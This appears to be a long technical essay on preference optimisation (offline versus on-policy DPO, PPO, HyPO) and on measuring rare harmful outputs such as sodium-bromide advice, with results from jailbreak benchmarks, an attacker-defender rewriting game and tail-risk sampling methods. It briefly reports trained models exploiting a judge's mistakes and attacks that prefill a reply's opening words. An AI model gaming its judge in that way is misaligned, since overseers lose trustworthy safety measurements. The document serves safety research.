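In Song and colleagues' two-feature example, comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ also determine the reward of $y_3$. Suppose the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 98.9%. The probability of $y_2$, the preferred response, falls from 33% to 1.1%. A policy that has learned the features' weights from the comparisons will assign the same probabilities, even though $y_3$ never appeared in training.

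They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The data consisted of 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which didn't include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the best response more likely. The comparisons covered all 16 features, so the data had enough information to identify the best response.

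Song and colleagues then removed the shared features. They used 500 responses with unrelated rewards and included only half in the data. DPO increased the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data contained no information about whether those responses were good.

This increase isn't inevitable. In the simple softmax model, ordinary gradient steps leave the sum of the seen logits unchanged. If all logits start equal, the total probability of the seen responses can never fall below its starting value, because the exponential function is convex. The increase in the simulation must therefore depend on some other detail, such as the starting probabilities or the optimizer. Without shared features, such details determine whether unseen responses gain or lose probability.

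Language models fall somewhere between the two simulations. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrased versions of the preferred response lost probability more slowly than rephrased versions of the dispreferred one. Training included neither set of rephrasings, so the models had generalized to new wording.

They also found that, in supervised training, learning one response written by ChatGPT raised the probability of others written by ChatGPT, however different their meanings. Similarity of style seems to have mattered more than similarity of content. Training that favours a fluent, confident recommendation of herbs may therefore also raise the probability of a fluent, confident recommendation of bromide.

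Supervised training on the right answer to one question also made a model more likely to give that answer to other questions, where it can be wrong. For example, sodium bromide is a legitimate answer to a question about disinfecting a hot tub, but training on that answer could make a model slightly more likely to suggest sodium bromide as a salt substitute.

Still, DPO often improves models. Razin and colleagues cite its success in general instruction following as evidence that displacement is often benign there. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also examines why DPO improves generation despite displacement. It attributes displacement to the lack of normalization in the implicit reward and adds a term that preserves the total probability of the two responses in each pair. Like PRO, this term would hold the total probability of unseen responses steady but wouldn't determine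 how much of it goes to harmful ones.

### Small effects over many steps

These experiments identify mechanisms that can raise or lower the probability of an unseen response, and in some cases predict the direction. Setting an upper limit on the bromide rate would also require knowing how much the probability changes in total over training.

Suppose the reference model recommends bromide once in a million answers and training takes 1,000 steps. If each step raises the log-probability of the bromide answer by 0.001 on average, the final rate is 2.7 in a million. If each step raises it by 0.01, the final rate is 2.2%. The difference would be hard to see in any single step. Razin and colleagues' theory concerns the rate of change at one moment, and they leave how probabilities change over a whole training run to future work.

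Developers can measure how much training changes the probability of a particular response without waiting for the model to produce it. They could write several answers that recommend bromide and compute their log-probabilities before and after training, as Ren and Sutherland did with rephrased responses. This works even for text with a probability of $10^{-56}$, and a large increase would be a useful warning. But the rate of bromide advice is the sum of the probabilities of every possible phrasing, so the written examples could become less likely while other phrasings become more likely.

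The refusal experiment measured the overall frequency of one kind of response by sampling answers and classifying them. This method works well for detecting a fall in refusals from 74% to 33%. But if bromide advice rose from one in a million answers to one in ten thousand, a sample of 1,000 answers would still contain none of it about 90% of the time.

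## Experiments comparing offline and on-policy training

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models generated all the pairs before training began, so there were no new samples to show that DPO was making refusals rarer. Methods that keep sampling during training could detect and correct such a change, at least for responses sampled often enough. Several groups have compared these methods with offline training, but few measured safety and none measured rare harms.

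### Safety rates on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues ran an early comparison of offline and on-policy training in 2024 with Llama-2-7B, now several generations old. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 response pairs that labels each response as safe or unsafe and ranks each pair separately for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

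Each run started from one of two models. The "Alpaca" model is Llama-2-7B after supervised training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The "Safe" model had further supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Two models not used in training scored the results, and helpfulness was measured relative to a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Starting model | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
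|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Offline DPO | Safe | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Offline DPO, no pairs of two unsafe responses | Safe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Offline DPO, only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | Safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Safe | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | Safe | 99.7% | −3.27 |
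| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Safe | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Safe | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Starting from the same Alpaca model, PPO reached 99.5% and offline DPO only 55.4%. But a better starting model and stricter filtering raised offline DPO to 95.8% without any new samples, closing about nine tenths of the gap. The filtering probably helped as it did in the refusal experiment, by concentrating training on direct evidence against unsafe responses.

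Iterative DPO is online DPO done in a few large rounds. Here a learned reward model labeled the responses, and the latest model became the new reference model in each round. The responses for round 1 came from the Safe model before any DPO, so that round was offline training on the model's own responses. It reached a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for training on the dataset's unfiltered pairs. From round 2 on, training used samples from a policy that DPO had already changed, and the safety rate rose to 99.7%. Some of that increase may come from the extra training and the new reference model.

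Iterative DPO produced a safer model than PPO, but a less helpful one. After four rounds, it scored −2.96 for helpfulness, while PPO from the same starting model scored 4.47. With the older Llama-1-7B, iterative DPO had a safety rate of 100.0% and PPO 98.6%, but PPO was again much more helpful.

A safety rate of 99.9% still allows one unsafe answer in a thousand, which is the rate of bromide answers in many of the examples above. The same rate could also describe either a model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand or a model that fails once in a thousand attempts on every prompt.

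### Sampling without new labels

Comparing PPO with offline DPO doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the two methods also differ in other ways. HyPO, the hybrid method that Song and colleagues derived from their coverage theory, differs less from DPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed preference pairs and, at each step, also samples responses from the current policy to estimate the reverse KL. These responses need no labels or reward scores.

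The KL term pushes a sampled response's probability down in proportion to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, or up if that log ratio is negative. Suppose training has raised the probability of the herb answer from 60% to 80% and that of the bromide answer from one in a million to 1%. Their log ratios are 0.29 and 9.2, so each time the policy samples the bromide answer, the KL term pushes it down 32 times as strongly as it would a sampled herb answer.

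This directly addresses the gap in the DPO loss. Three policies in the earlier table had equal DPO losses, and the KL term favours the one that recommends bromide 0.1% of the time over those that recommend it 20% or 90% of the time. The term contains no information about poison, so it also penalises harmless new answers and gives no reason to make bromide rarer than it was in the reference model.

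Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the TL;DR summarization task with two Pythia models, using three training runs for each result. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

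HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes over the data. On general chat, both methods trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. On summarization, HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's.

So unlabelled samples improve typical behaviour and reduce drift, but the remaining drift is far too large to guarantee that rare harmful outputs stay rare. By the earlier KL formula, the larger HyPO model's divergence of 48.98 is enough for an event with a reference probability of about $5 \times 10^{-22}$ to become certain.

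The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 49 amounts to at least 0.9 per token. On average, each token the policy generates is about two and a half times as likely as it would be under the reference model. Most of this difference may be a harmless change in style, but KL doesn't distinguish style from content. KL alone can guarantee that a harmful output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model stays below ten in a million only if the KL is under 0.000014.

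### Whether coverage explains the gap

Kim and colleagues tested their convergence theory, in which each round's samples improve the coverage of the next, on the same summarization task. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, wrote two summaries of each post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one. On-policy DPO repeated this for five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round.

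The two runs therefore started from the same model and the same data. Offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass, while on-policy DPO kept gaining in both win rate and reward. This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, since the on-policy run received five batches of new labels and the offline run reused one batch five times. The theory compares learners with equal numbers of pairs. In a closer test, the offline run would have used five different batches from the starting model.

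In a chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 31.97% on AlpacaEval before training. This rose to 45.44% after three rounds of on-policy DPO and to 41.26% after three passes of offline DPO. The offline model did slightly better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scoring 57.16 against 55.54. The win rate for an on-policy version of REBEL, which learns from differences in reward instead of preferences, peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. None of these experiments measured safety.

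Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed a more direct test of coverage. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement. For offline training, they used these labels directly. For online training, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to label pairs sampled from the current policy. Both methods used the IPO loss.

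At the same KL distance from the starting model, online training generally produced better responses than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap between their best results was smaller on the harmlessness dataset, the one most closely related to safety, than on the summarization and helpfulness datasets.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training works better merely because it collects a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline, so it saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online model in a different order. The shuffled data hardly narrowed the gap on most datasets, which suggests that wider coverage alone doesn't explain it. The probable exception was Chat Arena, a set of comparisons between chatbots, where the offline model came close to the online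 one.

This is evidence against a simple version of the coverage explanation, but it fits a more careful version. Suppose the online run passes through $T$ policies and takes equally many samples from each. The shuffled data then come from the average of these policies, $\mu$, which satisfies

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le T.$$

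The runs had about 4,000 steps, so the data source gives every response at least 1/4,000 of the probability that the final online policy gives it. The coverage ratio is therefore at most about 4,000, far below the $10^{470}$ that global coverage can require. But this is only single-policy coverage, and ordinary IPO lacks the pessimism that would make it sufficient. A model trained offline can raise the probability of responses that the online run never sampled, and no later batch will contain new samples to correct it.

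Another of their experiments supports this reading. They replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred response in each pair, which raises the probability of collected responses and so makes the policy less likely to move away from them. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. Larger models also benefited more from the shuffled data, with the remaining gap to online training narrowing on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

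Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline data were too low in quality. They collected pairs in which both responses came from a fully trained online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these high-quality responses barely improved on the starting model. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A model apparently learns little about the responses it does write from comparisons between two that it would almost never write.

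Accuracy on preference pairs also did not explain the online policies' advantage. The offline policies ranked the collected pairs correctly 60–70% of the time. The online policies were at or below chance on the same pairs but wrote better responses.

For a rare harm, then, having a harmful response in a large dataset isn't enough, because it also matters whether the comparison is relevant to what the policy currently tends to write. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* makes a similar case for online DPO.

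### How fresh the samples need to be

Sampling from a new policy after every update takes a lot of compute, so developers want to know how old the samples can be. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested this by changing $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that writes the responses. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never updated.

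The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model chose the best and worst of several responses to real users' prompts. The last row of the table shows results for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4o as judge) |
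|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not tested | 58.5% |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Every method with some fresh sampling clearly beat offline DPO, and the differences among them were small. In maths, samples up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. In chat, training was unstable at $s = 100$, though the prompt set was smaller and 32 steps were enough for a full pass over it. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data, performance likewise stayed constant under slight shuffling and fell once the order was mixed enough.

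These results are for typical quality. In maths, online and semi-online training also made the model's next-token distribution much more concentrated, and adding a term to preserve its variety didn't reliably prevent this. A concentrated policy produces fewer unusual answers, which may be good for safety. But the answers collected for labelling are also less varied, so training provides less evidence about what the model might do in unusual cases.

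### A model's own responses and those of other models

Self-generated pairs may have an advantage even without repeated sampling. *More is Less* (2025) compared several ways of building a safety dataset from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. Attacks succeeded least often, in every model family tested, when the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model chose the safer one. Using a stronger model's response as the preferred one gave the worst results, and choosing from a pool of responses by several models gave results in between.

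The paper attributes this order to how closely the data resemble the model's own output. When a stronger model always writes the preferred response, the two responses in a pair probably differ in style as well as safety, and a model can reduce its preference loss by learning the style. Ren and Sutherland found that responses with a similar style gain probability together, which makes this plausible.

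But self-generated pairs don't always help. In the refusal experiment they made refusals rarer, probably because most of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose more informative pairs. For each prompt, the model writes 50 candidate responses. A reward model scores each response's helpfulness, $r$, and a cost model scores its harmfulness, $c$, where a negative $c$ means safe. The preferred response is the safe candidate with the lowest product $rc$. For example, a helpful and clearly safe answer with $r = 3$ and $c = -4$ has a product of −12, while a curt refusal with $r = 0.5$ and $c = -10$ has a product of −5, so the helpful answer is preferred. The dispreferred response is the most harmful candidate, or an unhelpful one if none is harmful. If no candidate is safe, the method discards the prompt.

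They compared this with DPO on the dataset's own pairs and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to the 520 requests in the AdvBench benchmark. They then trained the models further on ordinary, harmless instructions and repeated the test.

| Model | Pairs | Harmful answers after DPO | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | Own responses | 58.1% | 84.4% |
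| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Own responses | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dataset | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Own responses | 0.19% | 71.3% |

Training on the models' own responses gave better results for Alpaca and Vicuna, while Mistral gave almost no harmful answers with either dataset. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from who wrote the responses, because Alpaca-7B had also generated the dataset's pairs, so both sets were close to its own output. Its improvement more likely comes from choosing the best and worst of 50 candidates.

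Vicuna's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.5% to 45.8% after training on instructions unrelated to harm. Even a proven limit on a model's harmful outputs would therefore apply only until someone fine-tuned the model again.

Drawing 50 candidates per prompt also helps with moderately rare harms. If a model recommends bromide once in a thousand answers, a set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including that advice. If the cost model rates the advice as dangerous, the method will choose that answer as the dispreferred response. With 10,000 similar prompts, roughly 490 pairs would include bromide. If the model recommended bromide only once in a million answers, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500,000 candidates included it.

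If every candidate response to a prompt is safe, two of them can still form a preference pair, but that pair only trains the model to be more helpful. In the maths experiments of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, training skipped a prompt when all the sampled answers were correct. In both cases, training gets no direct information about failures that don't appear in the samples.

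### Generating new prompts

All the methods so far sample new responses to a fixed set of prompts. Improvements on those prompts may not carry over to others. When *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained a model online with only chat prompts, the model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. On-policy training could similarly make a model's advice on low-sodium cooking safer without changing its answer to someone who wants to eliminate chloride.

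Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, generate new prompts during training. One language model, the attacker, rewrites requests from a fixed collection of harmful and harmless requests, and another, the defender, answers the rewritten versions. The defender learns to give safe alternatives to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. The attacker learns to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, and a judge rejects rewrites that change the original meaning. So as the defender improves, the attacker looks for the wordings that still cause mistakes.

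Paulus and colleagues trained both models with online DPO. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to attacks from three test sets. It also shows the results when they changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to find weaknesses | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
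| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Samples come from the latest models only | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an attacker that adapts to the defender roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests, but made little difference on HarmBench. Varying the prompts therefore seems to help, although training against a fixed attacker already provided much of the benefit.

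The full method samples responses from a moving average of the models' recent parameters. Sampling from the latest version instead made the defender much less safe (last row). Paulus and colleagues suggest that the latest model overfits to its most recent changes and that averaging makes training more stable. This result agrees with the evidence that slightly old samples are good enough, and suggests that they can be better than strictly on-policy ones.

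Adaptive attack programs still succeeded against the trained Qwen model on 7–25% of HarmBench requests, down from 45–62% for the original. Training also made a Llama model more reluctant to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its rate of useful answers to them fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Rewording requests doesn't necessarily introduce new subjects, because the attacker has to preserve the meaning of a request in the original collection. If nobody included a question about removing chloride from a diet, the attacker has no reason to invent one. If the collection did include that question, its label would probably be "harmless". The judge would then favour whichever answer complied more fully, which could well be the one that recommends sodium bromide.

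Averaging results across prompts can also hide weaknesses. Suppose researchers test 100 kinds of harmful request with 20 wordings each, and 5% of all attempts succeed. The successes might all involve the same five requests, or each of the 100 requests might have one wording that works. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore reports both the average success rate and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. In its tests with attack templates written by people, on-policy training made many requests safe against every template, even though the average success rate barely changed. The improvement was clearest for attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply, which usually determine whether it refuses.

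### When the labeller is wrong

Fresh samples help only if they are labelled correctly, and they tend to move away from the responses the labeller was trained on. Tang and colleagues found that as the online policy changed, the smaller preference model that labelled its responses agreed less and less with the larger model that stood for human judgement. In all their online runs, response quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. The labeller's declining accuracy may partly explain the fall.

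Some of these errors are easy to notice. In the chat experiments of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer as online training continued. The researchers compensated by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. An error about a specific poison would be much harder to find because it wouldn't change any obvious property of the responses as a whole.

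The form of the judgement also affects how well a model resists attacks. In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, HarmBench attacks succeeded three times as often against models trained with a judge that scored each response separately as against models trained with one that compared two responses side by side. The separately scored models had looked safer by the judge's scores during training, apparently because they had learned to exploit its mistakes.

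A small but consistent error can grow quickly in iterative DPO. Suppose an AI judge prefers the bromide answer to the herb answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more specific. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of $\log 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, exact training multiplies the probability of bromide relative to herbs by

$$e^{(\log 1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

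Suppose the starting model recommends herbs 60% of the time and bromide 0.1% of the time. If the curt answer nearly disappears, bromide rises to about 9% after one round. Xu and colleagues then make the latest model the new reference, as many iterative methods do. A second round again multiplies bromide's probability relative to herbs by 58, and bromide reaches 85%. If the original reference model stayed in place, exact training would stop at about 9%. Offline DPO might never have compared the two answers, so here on-policy sampling gives the judge's mistake more opportunities to affect the policy.

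If the judge correctly identifies sodium bromide as poisonous, the same process makes recommendations of it rarer in every round. The high safety rates on SafeRLHF suggest that the reward model there correctly classified most of the harms that the scoring models could detect. If the reward model and the scoring models had all missed the danger of sodium bromide, iterative DPO could have taught the model to recommend it while the measured safety rate stayed at 99.9%.

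Even nearly perfect labels don't ensure that on-policy DPO improves a model. Xu and colleagues also trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama to solve programming problems, using automated tests to check its answers. Before this training, the model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts. It solved 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. For many problems, the model couldn't write a correct program, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Those pairs weren't fully on-policy, which may partly explain why DPO failed. The same problem could arise in safety training if a model never answers a dangerous question well. A good answer would then have to come from elsewhere, or the prompt would drop out of the training data.

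## Measuring rare harmful outputs

On-policy training can correct a harmful response only after the policy has generated it. The number of samples therefore limits how many harmful responses training can correct, even if every response has a positive probability and every label is right. Likewise, the number of samples drawn in testing limits how many harmful responses a tester can find in the finished model.

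### What eight million samples contain

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the policy writes 32 responses to each of 250 prompts, for a total of eight million responses. If one response in a million recommends bromide, this advice will turn up eight times on average, and the chance that training never samples it is 0.03%. If the rate is one in a hundred million, it will turn up 0.08 times on average, and the chance that training never samples it is 92%. Over a billion queries, the deployed model would still give this advice about ten times.

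Sampling works better against a response that is becoming more common. Suppose the bromide answer starts with a probability of one in a hundred million, and side effects of training raise its log-probability by 0.01 per step. The table shows what happens if nothing corrects this increase.

| Step | Bromide answers per million responses | Average number sampled so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
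| 250 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 175 |

By step 600, while the answer is still rare, there is a 96% chance that it has been sampled at least once. Offline training would reach the rate in the last row without ever sampling the answer.

If each sampled bromide answer leads to a correction that lowers its log-probability by $d$, the upward drift and the corrections balance when

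$$p = \frac{g}{B\,d},$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability, $g$ is the drift per step and $B$ is the number of responses per step. With $g = 0.01$, $B = 8{,}000$ and $d = 1$, this gives 1.25 in a million. Weaker corrections or smaller batches raise the floor in proportion. Below it, the answer turns up too seldom for corrections to offset the drift. The answer may stay rare anyway, but then the cause is the starting model or the way training generalizes.

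Only responses that receive a score or label count towards $B$. If people label 10,000 of the eight million responses, the labelled set probably won't contain a one-in-a-million failure. The calculation also pools all prompts. If just one prompt asks about removing chloride from one's diet, only the 32 responses to that prompt are direct evidence of how the model answers it.

### What a clean test rules out

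After training, developers can sample the model again and count failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Samples, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, ten million responses a day |
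|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 per million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | 0.1 |

A test that finds no failures in 10,000 responses is thus compatible with 3,000 failures a day. The last column multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. The paper treats the result as a first approximation because real failures may not be independent.

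A good model can easily fail a strict test. If developers require three million samples without a failure, a model that fails once in a million responses has a 5% chance of passing. To pass 90% of the time, a model must have a failure rate of about 0.035 per million, far below the one-per-million limit that the test establishes.

The samples must also be independent draws from the prompts of interest. Taking 100 responses to each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 responses but only 100 prompts. If the model always fails on 1% of prompts, such a test has a 37% chance of including none of them.

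If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, the upper limit doubles. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, a test of three million responses produces 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

### The worst one percent

With 10,000 sampled responses, an estimate of CVaR at the 1% level averages only the 100 lowest rewards. Suppose a policy recommends bromide, with a reward of −90, in one of every 10,000 responses on average, and all its other responses have a reward of 10. The true CVaR is 9, but there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no bromide response and the estimate is 10. At the 0.01% level, the true CVaR is −90, but the estimate is the single lowest reward in the sample, which again has a 37% chance of being 10.

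A sample of 10,000 also can't rule out that 0.03% of answers have the worst possible score but none of them were sampled. By the earlier worst-case formula, these answers could lower the 1% CVaR by 3 points if scores span 100 points. They could also make up the entire tail over which the 0.03% CVaR is averaged.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to set a filter on a model's outputs. The model writes several responses to each test prompt, and both people and an automatic scorer rate how harmful they are. For every possible cut-off on the automatic score, the method finds each prompt's worst human rating among the responses that pass. It then chooses the loosest cut-off that keeps an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of those ratings (here an average over the most harmful outcomes) within a target. In use,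 the model keeps sampling until a response passes the filter. If the automatic scorer disagrees badly with people, the model has to sample more responses before one passes, but the guarantee still holds.

The test used 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B, and set the cut-off using 60% of the prompts. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. On the remaining prompts, the method kept CVaR within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes, but these tails are far too broad to isolate a one-in-a-million harm.

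The main guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the number of prompts grows without limit. It treats the estimate as normally distributed and calculates its uncertainty from the observed ratings. A harm that is missing from the sample therefore affects neither the estimate nor its margin of error. An alternative by Chen and colleagues holds for any sample size by using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole distribution of ratings. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that error is up to

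$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 1.36\%.$$

Since the error exceeds 1%, the limit on CVaR at the 1% level is the worst possible rating. Reducing the error to 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% tail, would take about 1.8 million prompts.

### Safety tests before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety test into training. The procedure sets some prompts aside and trains a policy under a deliberately strict limit on predicted harm. The policy then answers the held-out prompts, and a learned cost model scores the answers. The procedure returns the policy only if an upper confidence limit on the policy's average cost is below a threshold. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

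In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy passed the test and none proved unsafe on a larger dataset. The procedure guarantees that the chance of an unsafe result is at most 10%. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is 9.5%, so the experiment only just confirms the guarantee. In another experiment, with 4,000 prompts held out, the procedure produced a safe model at all five thresholds. An earlier method without the test failed to produce one at the two strictest thresholds, but each comparison was a single run.

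The guarantee covers only average cost. If a herb answer has a cost of −10, a bromide answer has a cost of 90 and the threshold is 0, a policy could recommend bromide in almost 10% of its answers and meet the requirement. The confidence limit also assumes that the average of the sampled costs is normally distributed. If bromide advice occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 4,000 test answers has a 67% chance of containing none.

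Developers could replace the cost with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so that the average cost is the failure rate. If none of 4,000 answers is harmful, the exact 95% upper limit on that rate is 0.075%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative that doesn't assume normality, gives a limit of 1.9% because it has to hold for every distribution of costs between 0 and 1.

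Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. Suppose developers train 20 policies whose failure rates are all slightly above the permitted limit and test each at 95% confidence. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one policy passes is about 64%. Developers should therefore choose a policy first and test it on fresh samples, or correct for the number of tests.

### Making harmful answers easier to sample

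The $3/n$ limit applies to direct sampling. Importance sampling can measure lower rates by drawing responses from a different model $q$ that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful response then counts as $\pi(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$ instead of 1, to correct for the difference between the models.

Suppose the policy recommends bromide once in 10,000 answers and $q$ recommends it 20% of the time, with the same mix of wordings. Each bromide answer from $q$ then has a weight of 0.0005. Among 500 samples from $q$, about 100 recommend bromide, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the policy would produce no bromide answer 95% of the time.

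In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create $q$ from the model under test. They find a direction in its internal activations that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, then push the activations in the unsafe direction as the model writes. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can mix in the original model's next-token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

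First, they measured how much a single answer misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random samples per request.

| Model | Harmful answer when taking the most likely tokens | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
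| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a rate of 63%. But the large differences between models suggest that judging errors alone don't explain the results.

Importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used the method to measure the effect of wording. They reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, none designed as an attack, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.13 in a million to 28% for the worst version.

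Direct sampling can check the high estimates but not the lowest, some of which are below one in a billion. The main danger is that $q$ rarely produces a harm that the original model can produce, which usually makes the estimate too low. The samples may contain no sign of this error. For example, a direction that turns refusals into compliance might never lead to bromide advice, since a question about salt substitutes doesn't call for a refusal. To make $q$ produce this harm more often, researchers would need examples of it or of something similar. They also need the model's weights and a judge that classifies sodium bromide as dangerous.

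### Searching for rare prompts

A failure can also be rare because few prompts cause it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem. Wu and Hilton drew random prompts from a known distribution and estimated how often the model's most likely next token was a particular target. Their models had one, two or four layers. For targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they established the true rates with 4.3 billion samples and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

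Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the target and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Another splits each activation vector, taken just before the model computes its logits, into two parts and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the combinations represent real prompts well only if the two parts are nearly independent.

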